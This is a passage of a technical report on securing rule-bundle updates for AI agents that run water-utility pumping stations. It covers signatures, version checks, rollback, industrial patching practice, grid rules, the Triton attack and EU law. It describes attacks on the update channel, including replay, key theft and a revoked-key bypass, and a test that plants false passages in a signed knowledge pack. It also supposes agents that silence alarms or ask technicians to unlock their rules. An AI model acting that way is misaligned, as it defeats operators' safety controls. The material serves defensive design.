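Microsoft doesn't seem to have built the system yet. The proposal is still marked "proposed" and lists the software as follow-up work. PyPI's *agt-policies* page describes an early version of the toolkit's next policy layer, and the features it lists don't include signed bundles, a trust root or a lockfile. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an independent assessment, reports that changing a policy still means editing a file, running tests and deploying the result. It also cites a security analysis that found 15 ways around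 the toolkit's controls, and signing a rule doesn't help if the agent can get around the program that enforces it.

Parts of the idea are already in use. Microsoft's *Governance* guide for APM, another of its tools, describes a lockfile that records every component an agent depends on. The guide also acknowledges gaps in APM, including settings that it accepts but doesn't yet enforce.

A small package called agent-guards already delivers signed rules to agents on their owners' machines. According to Socket's *agent-guards* page, the package scans for hidden instructions, leaked passwords and dangerous code, and requests new rules about once a day. The request contains only the type of program and the version of its rules. If a new bundle fails the package's checks, the package discards it and keeps the old rules. The owner can turn updates off, and every result identifies the rules that produced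 it.

| Attack | The Update Framework | Microsoft's proposal | agent-guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of an old update | The agent refuses lower version numbers | The agent loads only the bundle in its lockfile, and the operator sets a minimum version | The package never returns to older rules by itself |
| Withholding of a new update | Signed statements expire | Bundles expire, after 365 days by default | The owner can see when the package last checked |
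| Theft of a signing key | The thief may need several keys, and the publisher can replace them | The operator can block the key, and the publisher can revoke bundles signed with it, but one key is enough to sign | The package contains a single public key, so replacing it takes a new version of the package |

The simple design of agent-guards is reasonable for a laptop whose owner can reinstall the package in a minute. It would be a poor choice for 400 agents at pumping stations, because replacing one stolen key would require installing new software on every machine.

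Four of the package's checks once returned results such as "safe" or "no known vulnerabilities" when the lookup behind them had failed or never run. A station that can't reach the log could make the same mistake with revocations. It should report "no revocation known as of the last visit", with the date of that visit, and never just "not revoked".

### Testing the checks on a Raspberry Pi

In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis published a test of such checks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, which they disconnected from all networks. They ran the checks on knowledge packs, which are collections of documents that a model uses when it answers questions. They didn't test rule sets, but the same checks on origin, version and date apply to both.

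The pack contained 950 encyclopedia passages, a search index and a signed list of hashes. Preparing the passages for search took the device almost 29 minutes, while checking the finished pack took about 4.5 milliseconds. At that speed, checking a bundle on all 400 of the utility's agents would take less than two seconds of computing time in total, which is too little to justify skipping a check.

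They then compared two programs. The basic one accepted any pack with correct hashes and a signature from a trusted key. The layered one also checked the version number, the expiry date, whether the key had been revoked, and whether the pack suited the device's embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching.

| Pack | Basic check | Layered check |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine newer pack | Accepts | Accepts |
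| Older pack | Accepts | Rejects |
| Current version sent again | Accepts | Rejects |
| Expired pack | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pack for a different embedding model | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but labeled with the current key's name | Accepts | Rejects |
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejects | Rejects |
| Pack with an altered passage | Rejects | Rejects |
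| Pack with an index from another build | Rejects | Rejects |
| Correctly signed pack with false content | Accepts | Accepts |

The basic check accepted six of the nine attacks between the first and last rows, and the layered check rejected all nine. The layered check took only 0.02 milliseconds longer on the genuine pack.

The first version of the layered program accepted a signature from any trusted key, including the revoked one, and then checked whether the key named in the pack, rather than the key that made the signature, had been revoked. A thief with the revoked key could sign a pack, name the current key in it and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found this serious flaw in review, corrected it and repeated the tests. Microsoft's proposal checks the operator's blocked list before it verifies the signature, so whoever builds it will have to make sure that both steps check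 the same key.

The layered check also relies on conditions that the study didn't test. Expiry depends on the device's clock, and someone who can set the clock back can make an expired pack look valid. The device must also keep a record of the last version it installed. If the utility restored a station's computer from an old backup, the computer might lose its record of version 8 and accept version 7 again. Finally, the software must load the same data it checked. According to PyPI, Microsoft's early policy layer addresses a similar problem by keeping its prepared rules outside the agent's working folder, so that the agent can't overwrite them between the check and their use.

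#### A correctly signed pack full of false answers

To make the pack with false content, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that a model with three billion parameters had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the pack, gave it a higher version number and signed it with the publisher's current key.

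Both programs accepted the pack, which met their rules. The number of correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. Further checks on the answers caught only one of the 14 planted answers. One check required the retrieved passages to resemble the question, and the false passages resembled it more closely than most genuine ones because they repeated it. Others tested whether the passages supported the answer, which the false passages did.

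The fall to zero applies to the targeted questions, not to the assistant as a whole, because the model had previously answered those questions correctly and the false passages were written to match them. Still, the result shows that better delivery checks can't make up for bad content. This is also true of rules, and a malicious rule could take effect even more reliably than a false passage. The model repeated the planted answer in fewer than half of the cases, but ordinary software that enforces a rule file would apply a malicious permission every time.

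Rules are easier to check than knowledge packs. An engineer can read every line of a short rule bundle before signing it, but few people would read 1,100 passages closely enough to find 150 false ones. Nobody can check a new guard model by reading it, so the utility has to rely on the independent tester.

### Undoing an update when old versions are refused

Refusing old versions protects the agents from replayed updates, but it also makes a bad update harder to undo. Suppose version 8 of the rules stops a pump. Version 7 worked well, but the agents now reject it because its number is too low. Switching off the version check would let the operator restore version 7, but it would also let an attacker replay old updates.

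The publisher can restore old rules by issuing them again under a higher version number. For example, it copies the rules from version 7 into a new bundle, calls it version 9 and signs it. The agents accept it like any other update. An attacker can't renumber an old copy of version 7 in the same way, because changing the number invalidates the signature.

In Microsoft's design, version 9 would have a different hash from version 7 because the manifest contains the version number and date. But the rule files in both versions would have identical hashes, so an engineer could confirm at once that the old rules had returned unchanged. The publisher would also revoke version 8 to keep anyone from installing it again. Revocation is permanent, so if the publisher revoked the wrong bundle, it would have to reissue the same rules under another new number.

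If the publisher no longer exists, the operator can't sign a version 9 in the publisher's name, but it can copy the old rules into its own bundle, sign that with its own key and remove the publisher's bundle from the lockfile. Adding the new bundle without removing the publisher's would not be enough where prohibitions always override permissions, because the ban that stopped the pump would still apply.

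At a disconnected station, version 9 might arrive a month late. The technician who delivers version 8 can therefore also leave a signed version 9 with the old rules, which a technician called out to a stopped pump could activate immediately. However, this file would also lift the ban on silencing alarms, so anyone who could activate it could undo the safety fix. Activation should therefore require a code from a second person, in line with the utility's policy that two people must approve removing a ban. The file should also expire once version 8 has proved reliable. The next real update has to be version 10, even if no one uses version 9.

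### Carrying the alarm rule to a pumping station

The utility wrote the alarm rule, so it is both publisher and operator. The trust root at each station lists the outside company and the utility as separate publishers, and technicians installed the utility's public keys when they set up the agents.

At the office, an engineer checks that the finished bundle's hash matches the one recorded during the tests, then signs the bundle as version 8. The signing key is in a hardware device that never leaves the building. A second employee, with a different key, signs a lockfile containing the bundle's hash and a dated statement, valid for 45 days, that version 8 is the current version. In the first maintenance window, this statement applies only to the 20 trial agents, and the other 380 get a new one saying that version 7 is still current for them.

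The technician carries these files to the station, along with an up-to-date list of revoked bundles and keys, which is also signed. The station's computer reads the files but runs no programs from the memory stick. It then makes the following checks.

| Check | What the station finds | What the check could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Size and contents | One small rule file, as listed in the manifest | A program hidden among the rules |
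| Publisher and key | The utility's name and a pinned key that nobody has revoked | A bundle from a stranger, or one signed with a key known to be stolen |
| Signature and hashes | Both match | A change made to the file on the way |
| Kind of rule | One new prohibition and no new permissions | A bundle that also opens a route to the internet |
| Version | 8, which is higher than 7 | An old bundle that still allows agents to silence alarms |
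| Date | A statement signed three days ago | A memory stick that has been in a drawer since the summer |
| Lockfile | The hash of the bundle that passed the trial | A genuine bundle that nobody tested |

The second employee's signature matters most if a thief steals the engineer's key. The thief could sign a version 9 that allows alarms to be silenced, and it would pass the checks on publisher, signature and version. The lockfile would stop it unless the thief also replaced the lockfile, which travels on the same memory stick. Requiring a different key for the lockfile means the thief would need both keys.

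If any check fails, the station keeps version 7 and the technician takes the rejected files back to the office. Until someone finds the cause, the account settings still prevent the agents from silencing high-priority alarms.

Agents may keep following the old rules even after an update passes its check. In OpenAgentLock, a program that checks agents' actions against a catalog of rules, sessions that are already running keep the old rules until they reload. This avoids disrupting work in progress, but a maintenance agent's session may last for weeks. The technician should therefore reload each agent and record the hash of the rules it is using. An engineer at the office then compares the records from all the stations and can immediately spot any station still reporting version 7 after its visit, well before the 45 days run out.

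Before leaving, the technician also tries the rule on a simulated alarm. The agent should be able to read the alarm's history but not silence it. This test takes a few minutes and can reveal problems that checking a signature would not. For example, if a station's alarm software uses another name for the request to silence an alarm, the agents could go on silencing alarms even though the bundle is genuine, current and correctly installed.

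## Installing updates where the system cannot stop: what industrial practice offers

The utility updates its agents once a month because it treats them like the rest of its control equipment. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT), meaning the computers that run pumps, valves, turbines and production lines. OT owners have long had updates they can't install right away. An operator of agents should copy their sensible delays but not the ones caused by neglect.

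### Why plants patch slowly

A refinery or waterworks runs around the clock, and installing a patch may mean restarting a computer that controls it. *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (IEC 62443-2-3, 2015), an international guide to patching, notes that most owners therefore wait for a planned outage. These maintenance windows may come quarterly, yearly or less often. Some critical systems have none, so a patch that needs a shutdown can't be installed.

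Besides restarting the system, the owner has to find out which devices need each patch, try it on a test system, make backups before and after, test again before handing the equipment back, and record the change. Often the supplier has to approve the patch too. If a control system runs on Windows, for instance, a Windows patch isn't safe to install until the control system's supplier has tested the two together. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of the field, lists this revalidation among the causes of infrequent patching, along with continuous operation and a lack of suitable tools. A patch can also affect a system's certification, according to ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Importance and Challenges of OT Patching in Line with ISA/IEC 62443-2-3*.

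Control systems typically stay in service for decades, and some outlast their supplier's support, after which nobody writes patches for them.

Patches can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. IEC warns that patches can be incompatible with the control software or slow it down, and that antivirus programs can raise false alarms. If an antivirus program removes a harmless file that a pump's controller needs, it may do as much harm as an attack.

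### How long the delays are

Survey results on how often industrial operators install patches differ widely. TXOne, which sells security products for industrial equipment, surveyed 150 executives for its 2024 report. SecurityWeek reported that 85 percent of their organizations didn't patch regularly, and most installed patches quarterly or less often. The executives mainly blamed a lack of skilled staff (48 percent), fear of disruption (47 percent) and a lack of supplier support or testing (43 percent).

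TXOne Networks' *2026 Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026) is based on a November 2025 survey of 200 executives. Ninety percent said they patched frequently or very frequently, but only 24 percent said updates reached more than 90 percent of their equipment, according to TXOne Networks' *From Visibility to Action*.

Plants are unlikely to have changed that much between the two surveys, so the wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. A company that patches the same few machines every month can truthfully say it patches often. The utility should therefore measure how many of its 400 agents run the current rules, which is more informative than how often it sends rules out.

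In *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) found 68,243 industrial devices that anyone could reach over the internet. Many were visibly running outdated software with critical flaws that their owners had left unpatched for years after disclosure. This probably overstates the usual delay, because owners who expose a controller to the internet are likely to be careless about patches too. Some of the devices were also decoys set up to attract attackers.

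Delaying an update often does little harm. *Launched*, in which the industrial-security company Dragos introduces its review of 2025, sorts new vulnerabilities by urgency. Three percent needed action at once, 71 percent could wait for the next maintenance cycle or be handled with compensating controls, and 27 percent weren't worth fixing. Attackers were exploiting 4 percent. These figures support delaying most patches, as long as the owner can identify the few urgent ones.

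Identifying critical patches in time is getting harder. In 2025, the median time between a vulnerability's disclosure and a public exploit was 24 days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will let attackers develop exploits very quickly once a patch is released. It advises organizations to set a target for installing critical patches on every affected machine, measure how far they fall short, and then ask which of their precautions are necessary and which are habit.

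### IEC 62443-2-3 as a procedure

IEC's guide turns patching into a routine that an operator of agents can largely copy.

1. The operator lists every device that can receive updates and records the version installed on each.
2. It checks on a regular schedule which newer versions exist.
3. It finds out which of these the supplier has tested and declared compatible.
4. It tests them on a system that accurately reflects the real one.
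5. It schedules the patches that pass for the next opportunity that safety and operations allow.
6. It updates its records at least every quarter.

For the utility, a "device" is an agent together with its model, guard model, rule set, tool permissions and sandbox settings, since an update can change any of them. Quarterly records would be too infrequent, because with monthly updates they could be three versions behind.

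The guide also gives every patch one of eleven states, so everyone involved knows how far along it is. The last column shows how the states apply to a new guard model from the utility's outside publisher.

| State | Who manages it | Example: a new guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Supplier or operator | The guard's developer has published it, but nobody has tried it with the agents |
| In Test | Supplier | The agents' publisher is testing it |
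| Not Approved | Supplier | It failed because it blocks ordinary sensor readings |
| Not Applicable | Supplier | It only improves the screening of images, which these agents don't handle |
| Approved | Supplier | It passed the publisher's tests |
| Released | Supplier or operator | The publisher offers it to customers |
| In Internal Test | Operator | The utility is replaying its own logs |
| Not Authorized | Operator | It failed at the utility, or the utility doesn't need it |
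| Authorized | Operator | It meets the utility's standards |
| Effective | Operator | The utility has posted it for technicians to install |
| Installed | Operator | It is running at the station |

The most useful distinction is between "Approved" and "Authorized". The publisher can confirm that a guard works with its agents, but only the utility can test it against the equipment at 40 stations. The utility wrote the alarm rule itself, so that rule skips the supplier's states. Under the guide, an operator may release updates for systems it developed itself.

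The guide is a technical report, so its recommendations are not binding. According to IEC's catalog, the first edition came out in June 2015, and IEC planned to keep its text unchanged until 2024. That edition was still current in January 2025, when Standards Australia adopted it word for word as *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025). An operator writing the guide into a contract should check whether IEC has revised it since then.

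### What the North American grid rule accepts instead of a patch

NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American power grid, sets binding time limits in *CIP-007-6*. The standard covers companies whose computer systems could have a medium or high impact on the grid. It doesn't apply to water utilities, but they face much the same problem.

A company must check at least every 35 days whether new security patches apply to its systems. It then has 35 days to install each applicable patch, write a dated mitigation plan, or revise an existing one. The plan states what the company will do about the weakness and by when. Instead of installing a patch, the company might disable the vulnerable service, which may also protect against other flaws in that service.

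There is no maximum time for carrying out the plan. The deadline can be an event, such as the next scheduled outage of at least two days. A senior manager or a delegate must approve any extension. NERC says the aim is for companies to know about and manage their weaknesses, which doesn't always mean installing the patch. In threatening weather, for example, leaving a system alone may be safer than changing it.

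Companies could easily use this flexibility as an excuse for delay. Alrich (2017) describes a company whose auditor had told it that explaining the delay and promising a date wasn't enough. The plan also has to say how the company will deal with the weakness. Energy Central, however, published a complaint that the rule is too rigid, because a company has to install every applicable patch or mitigate the weakness it fixes, even if that weakness poses almost no risk. This takes time away from the patches that matter.

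Both complaints have some merit, and the alarm rule shows why a fixed cycle is a poor substitute for judging urgency. If the utility used both periods in full, it could take 70 days just to produce a plan. Its agents would silence 84 alarms in that time, at a rate of one per 100,000 actions. The FDA's time limits for medical devices at least depend on how dangerous the weakness is.

Some evidence suggests that regulation helps. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 industrial-security professionals, of whom 22 percent reported an incident in the past year. Regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety risks. However, only about 73 organizations reported incidents. Of those incidents, 13 percent led to financial losses or compromised data and 8 percent to safety risks, so the comparison rests on perhaps 15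 cases. It also covers regulations of every kind, and regulated companies may simply have larger security budgets.

The closest equivalent to a rule bundle in CIP-007 is a set of malware patterns, the descriptions that antivirus programs use to recognize attacks. The standard requires companies to have a process for testing and installing new patterns but sets no deadline. NERC's guidance suggests that a workstation where people plug in portable media might get new patterns at once with minimal testing, but that equipment a false alarm could disrupt should get them only after thorough testing.

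The utility could do the same if it divided the work differently. At present, the same agents order parts and adjust pumps. If one agent at each station handled suppliers' messages and had no access to the pumps, it could receive new message filters early, and a faulty filter would delay only orders. NERC asks companies to test only whether new patterns disrupt the system, not whether they detect malware. The utility would also have to test whether a new rule stops the behavior it was written for.

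The time limits will stay in the successor standard, CIP-007-7.1, which the US energy regulator, FERC, approved in March 2026 in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). It takes effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), though companies may adopt it earlier. NERC's *CIP-007-7*, which the approved version corrects in places, keeps both 35-day periods and the mitigation plan.

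The new standards also let owners choose their own alternative where old equipment can't meet certain other requirements, such as keeping security logs for 90 days. FERC worried that nobody outside the company would know how often owners used this exception, so it told NERC to set criteria for it and make owners report each use. An operator who can't install an agent's update should have a similar choice and a similar duty to report it.

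### The 2017 attack on a safety controller

An update path can be more dangerous than a missing update. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These are separate computers that shut equipment down in an emergency, much like the fixed limits that the utility keeps beyond its agents' reach.

According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers moved from the plant's office network through its operations network to the safety system. There they installed malicious software, now called Triton, that added their own instructions to the controllers. With it, they could have kept the controllers from shutting the plant down in an emergency. The US government attributes the attack to a Russian state research institute.

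Bugs in Triton, the attackers' malware, saved the plant. They caused several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant shut down automatically. The investigation that followed uncovered the intruders.

Engineers need to be able to change a safety controller's logic, and the attackers used that ability. A physical key switch was meant to restrict it. Engineers turn the key to "program" to change the controller and back to "run" when they finish. At the attacked plant, the switch was in the program position, according to a Dragos report cited in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. The safety system was also connected to the operations network, contrary to recommended practice.

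After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on the manufacturer's advice never to leave a controller in program mode, to remove the key and lock it away, and to show an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in the program position. The FBI adds that owners should regularly check who has the keys.

#### What the key switch teaches about consent

The key switch is a form of local consent. A change takes effect only if someone at the site physically allows it by turning a key, which a remote attacker can't do. The idea was sound, but the switch stayed in the position that allows changes, so a single act of consent covered every later change, including the attackers'.

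Local consent for agents should therefore cover only one update. The utility could fit each station's computer with a key switch that makes the rule folder writable for an hour. The folder would then lock itself, even if the technician forgot to remove the key. The control room would see an alarm while the folder was writable. Someone who broke into the utility's office could then no longer change all 400 agents overnight, even if the stations were later connected to a network.

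A turned key shows only that somebody was present, so the station still has to check the update's signature, version and lockfile. Without those checks, a technician who turned the key for a forged bundle would let it in. Technicians should turn the key only on instructions from the office, because they read reports written by the agents, and an agent trying to finish a task might use a report to ask for the switch to be opened.

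Industry often neglects this kind of consent. Half of the incidents in Christopher's survey involved unauthorized access from outside, yet no more than 13 percent of respondents had fully introduced real-time approval of remote sessions, which requires someone to agree before an outsider can connect.

### Comparing exposure windows

Local consent and testing take time, during which the agents remain unprotected. The exposure window is the time from the discovery of a dangerous behavior until a given agent is protected against it. If automatic installation would protect the utility's agents in 4 days, while testing and waiting for the monthly update window would take 24, automatic installation looks six times better by this measure.

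An interim control changes the comparison. If it starts on day *d* and removes a share *e* of the risk until the permanent fix arrives on day *T*, the agents' total risk equals that of

*d* + (*T* − *d*)(1 − *e*)

days without any protection. With an interim control from day 2 that removes 90 percent of the risk, this is 2 + 22 × 0.1 = 4.2 days, almost the same as automatic installation. If the control removes only 50 percent, the result is 2 + 22 × 0.5 = 13 days.

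The last column of the table shows the 380 agents that would wait for a second window under the staged release described earlier and so would get the rule on day 54.

| Option | Fix on day 24 | Fix on day 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monthly window, no interim control | 24 days | 54 days |
| The same, with a control that removes 50 percent | 13 days | 28 days |
| The same, with a control that removes 90 percent | 4.2 days | 7.2 days |
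| Automatic installation | 4 days for all agents | – |

If one action in 100,000 silences an alarm, the 400 agents would together silence about 29 alarms in 24 days of full exposure, about 16 in 13 days, and about five in 4.2 days. A missed window adds 15 days of exposure with the weaker control but only three with the stronger one. An operator who can't shorten the wait should therefore put most of its effort into the interim control.

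Automatic installation also carries a risk that is not included in the table. Suppose one untested update in 100 has a fault that testing would have caught. If a faulty update does as much harm as 20 days of exposure, faults add the equivalent of 0.2 days to the average, which makes the two options equal. A fault that stopped pumps at all 40 stations could easily do more harm than that.

The formula assumes that every day is equally dangerous. That is roughly true for agents that silence alarms on their own, except during storms. It is less true for attacks, which become more likely once someone publishes a method. If publication takes 24 days, the 2025 median, the utility's fix would arrive on the same day as the method, and agents in the second group would face a month of much greater danger.

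#### Where a 90 percent control comes from

Operators usually have to design interim controls themselves. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, examined 1,391 vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited, from a catalog kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They estimated that about 65 percent could affect industrial sites. Only 13 percent of the 1,391 came with a specific workaround or mitigation that operators could use instead of the patch.

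To fill the gap, Huff and colleagues used descriptions of how the attacks work to derive 252 workarounds for 198 of the vulnerabilities. The most common was network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part can't reach the others. The team estimated that many of the workarounds would be highly effective, but recommends laboratory tests as future work.

Another industrial method is virtual patching, in which a device on the network detects and blocks an attack before it reaches the unpatched machine. The utility could put a similar filter in front of each alarm system to reject agents' requests to silence an alarm. The account settings described earlier also reject these requests if they work as intended.

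An interim control may remove 90 percent of the risk or only 50, depending on which failures it still allows. If the account settings still let agents raise the alarm thresholds, the figure could be far below 90. Having technicians check for silenced alarms once a day might catch half of them in time. The utility can estimate this better by giving agents simulated alarms with the control in place and counting how many still fail to sound.

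### What an out-of-date agent may do

Sometimes an update doesn't arrive. The utility's signed statements expire after 45 days, so an agent can detect that its rules may be out of date. Someone has to decide in advance whether the agent should then continue as before, lose its riskier tools step by step, or stop.

| Response | Main danger | What an attacker gains by withholding updates |
|---|---|---|
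| Continue | Known dangers persist, and nobody feels any pressure to fix them | The agents stay open to an attack that the missing update would have prevented |
| Lose tools step by step | An agent may lack a tool in an emergency, and staff have to take over its work | The agents become less useful, but the most important functions remain |
| Stop | Pumps may go unattended, and people may no longer know how to do the agents' work | A shutdown, without having to forge anything |

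Stopping was the right choice at the petrochemical plant, but if the pumps at a pumping station stop, streets may flood or customers may lose their water. An automatic stop also gives attackers an easy way to cause harm. Someone who can't forge a signature may still be able to steal memory sticks or damage the device that holds the signing key. If all 400 statements carried the same date, such an attack would stop all 400 agents on the same day.

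Continuing past the expiry date is reasonable for a short time, particularly if nobody knows of a specific danger. But if an agent can continue forever, the expiry date is meaningless. The attacker in this case wants the agents to keep running under old rules and only has to keep people from noticing that they are.

The step-by-step method is the best of the three for the utility, provided tools are removed in a sensible order. For each tool, the utility should compare the damage the agent could do with it to the damage that might result from removing it. The utility can remove supplier messaging first, because messaging exposes the agent to new attacks and a person can order parts by telephone. The agent should keep access to the backup pump throughout, within the fixed limits in the pump's own controller.

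| Days since the last valid statement was signed | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 45 | Everything its rules allow |
| 46 to 60 | The same, except for ordering parts and exchanging messages with outsiders; the control room gets an alert |
| 61 to 90 | Adjust pump schedules only with a technician's approval |
| More than 90 | Read sensors, file reports and start the backup pump |

The software around the agent has to enforce this schedule, since an agent trying to finish a task might ignore it. Removing a tool halfway through a task can also be dangerous. If an agent has switched off a pump for a test and then loses permission to switch it on again, the pump stays off. The software should remove tools only between tasks and hand any unfinished task to a person.

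The schedule covers agents that are old but have no particular known danger. When the utility knows of one, it should restrict the affected tool immediately and leave the other tools alone, as it did with the alarm accounts.

Operators also need a way to extend the deadline. If a flood closes the roads for weeks, two people at the utility could jointly approve another 30 days, much as the grid rule lets a senior manager extend a mitigation plan. They would need to be able to approve the extension at the station if the office's signing device were lost. Staff should also practice running the stations with the agents' tools removed, because an attacker gains much less from disabling the agents if people can do their work for a while.

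### Where the industrial comparison fails

Slow patching works in industry mainly because the danger usually comes from outside. A controller with a serious flaw can run safely for years if no attacker can reach it. An agent that silences alarms is already inside and uses access that the utility gave it. Dividing the network, the most common workaround in the study by Huff and colleagues, would not stop it. The utility's usual interim control should be to narrow the agent's permissions, because that would stop it from silencing alarms.

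Calendar time is also a poor measure of an agent's exposure, which grows with the number of actions the agent takes. If the utility doubled the number of agents, it would have to halve the exposure window to keep the expected number of silenced alarms the same.

Industrial tests also apply only partly to AI agents. If a patched controller works on an accurate copy of the plant, it will very probably work in the plant. But a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, as Qwen did when Cohere repeated its test. After marking an update to an agent's model or guard as "Installed", the utility should therefore continue monitoring and add the results to the record, such as how many alarms the agents tried to silence in the following month.

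The comparison with industrial plants makes agents look harder to update than they are in one respect. Plants wait for a maintenance window because a patch may need a restart, a supplier's approval and days of work. Adding a one-line ban takes much less work, although the technician still has to reload the agents. The pumps keep running during the reload because they have their own controllers.

The utility could therefore keep the monthly window for new models, guard models and sandbox software, and let technicians install simple bans at any time after testing. If testing took four days and the visits two, the alarm rule would be in place on day 6 instead of day 24. With the 90 percent interim control from day 2, the agents' exposure would equal 2.4 unprotected days, less than with automatic installation. Even with the 50 percent control, it would equal only four. A small file can still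 do great damage, as CrowdStrike's crash showed, so the utility should try each ban on one agent per station before reloading the other nine.

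## Legal duties, support periods and agents without a supplier

The utility could write the alarm rule itself, but it can't repair a guard model or the program that runs its agents. It needs a publisher to keep supplying fixes for both as long as the agents are in use. European law is starting to require this of companies that sell agents, but often nobody has that duty when an operator assembles an agent from free parts.

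### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that exchange data with a device or network. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), it applies to software that customers install and run themselves but generally not to software that a provider runs remotely. It therefore covers local agents that companies sell, but usually not hosted ones. The Act would cover the utility's agents even if they had no internet connection, because they exchange data with pumps and alarm systems.

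Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. It must fix vulnerabilities without delay, supply the fixes free of charge and, where technically feasible, keep them separate from new features. Where automatic security updates are applicable, the manufacturer must turn them on by default. It must also give users an easy way to opt out and let them postpone an update.

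The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, exempt products from automatic updates if users wouldn't reasonably expect them, especially in industrial settings where an update could disrupt operations. So an office agent would normally update itself unless its owner objects, while the utility can keep approving each update by hand. The publisher of the utility's agent must still tell the utility about vulnerabilities and offer the fixes promptly.

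These duties last for a support period, which must reflect how long customers will probably use the product. The minimum is five years unless the expected use is shorter, and according to the recitals, industrial products often stay in use much longer. At the time of purchase, the manufacturer must state the month and year in which support ends. Each fix must remain available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later.

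Operators who stay on an old version may stop receiving fixes for it. The Act allows a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version to fix only the newest one, provided that customers get it free and pay nothing extra to adapt their hardware and software. The Act doesn't specify whether the cost of retesting at 40 stations counts as an adaptation cost.

A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and deliver a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. For a severe security incident, such as malicious code in the channel that delivers updates, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month after the details. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines run from the moment an initial assessment makes the manufacturer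 reasonably certain of the problem. The official reporting platform doesn't record that moment for exploited flaws, so manufacturers have to keep their own evidence of it, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) points out.

Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties start in stages. The table includes Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's dates for the EU's AI Act, which reflect changes made by an amending law, the Digital Omnibus.

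| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements for high-risk uses that the Act itself lists |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's other duties for manufacturers, including updates and support periods |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate |

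Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are subject only to the reporting duty, unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. According to Orrick, the European Commission's July 2026 guidance treats later downloads of the same software version as part of the original release. If the utility buys more copies of agent software in 2028 that was first sold in 2026, the publisher may therefore not owe the utility a support period.

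### Is a new rule a security update?

The Act doesn't define "security update", so whether an update counts as one depends on what it fixes. A vulnerability is a flaw "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". If a supplier's message could trick an agent into silencing an alarm, a rule that prevents this fixes a vulnerability, and the publisher must supply it. The form of the fix matters little, because the recitals accept changes to a product's functions if their only purpose is to lower the security risk. This suits agents better than the American law on medical devices, which the FDA reads as requiring changes to code.

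Agents that silence alarms on their own are a harder case, because nobody is exploiting anything. But the Act also requires products to minimize the harm they do to the availability of other devices' services, and an alarm provides no service while it is muted. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its product fails a requirement must correct it immediately. A publisher could reply that the Act concerns cybersecurity and leaves other safety risks to other laws. The argument for a duty to correct these agents seems slightly stronger, but the requirement doesn't apply until December 2027, so no court has tested it.

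The publisher probably doesn't have to report such behavior, because the duty to report covers only flaws that a malicious actor has exploited. It can still do so voluntarily. An operator who wants to hear about accidental dangers can use the contract to require the publisher to disclose them.

### How the AI Act treats changes after sale

The AI Act, also from 2024, puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk AI systems. The provider is roughly the publisher, and the Act calls the operator the deployer. As adopted, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, and its recitals give systems that monitor water pressure as an example. The utility's agents adjust pump schedules and handle alarms, so they may well be high-risk under the Act.

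The provider of such a system must collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its life and report serious incidents. The deployer must monitor the system in use and tell the provider about risks. The duty to report serious incidents can apply without an attacker, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited flaws, but it requires actual harm, such as an injury or a lasting disruption of the water supply. Both duties may therefore not apply when an alarm is silenced but no damage results.

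A change counts as a substantial modification under the AI Act if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn after sale, the provider can describe future changes in the original assessment, and those changes don't count as substantial modifications. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work much the same way.

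An operator becomes the provider, even if it sells nothing, when it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, if the publisher sells an agent for writing reports and the utility connects it to the pumps as a safety component, the utility takes on the provider's duties, even though it may not be able to inspect the agent's model.

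### When a changed rule set needs a new assessment

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an update that the manufacturer releases on the market is a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, changes the nature of the hazard, or increases the security risk. A security fix that lowers the risk and doesn't change the product's purpose doesn't count. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, expects the final guidance to reduce the risk that routine fixes cause disproportionate work (*European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*).

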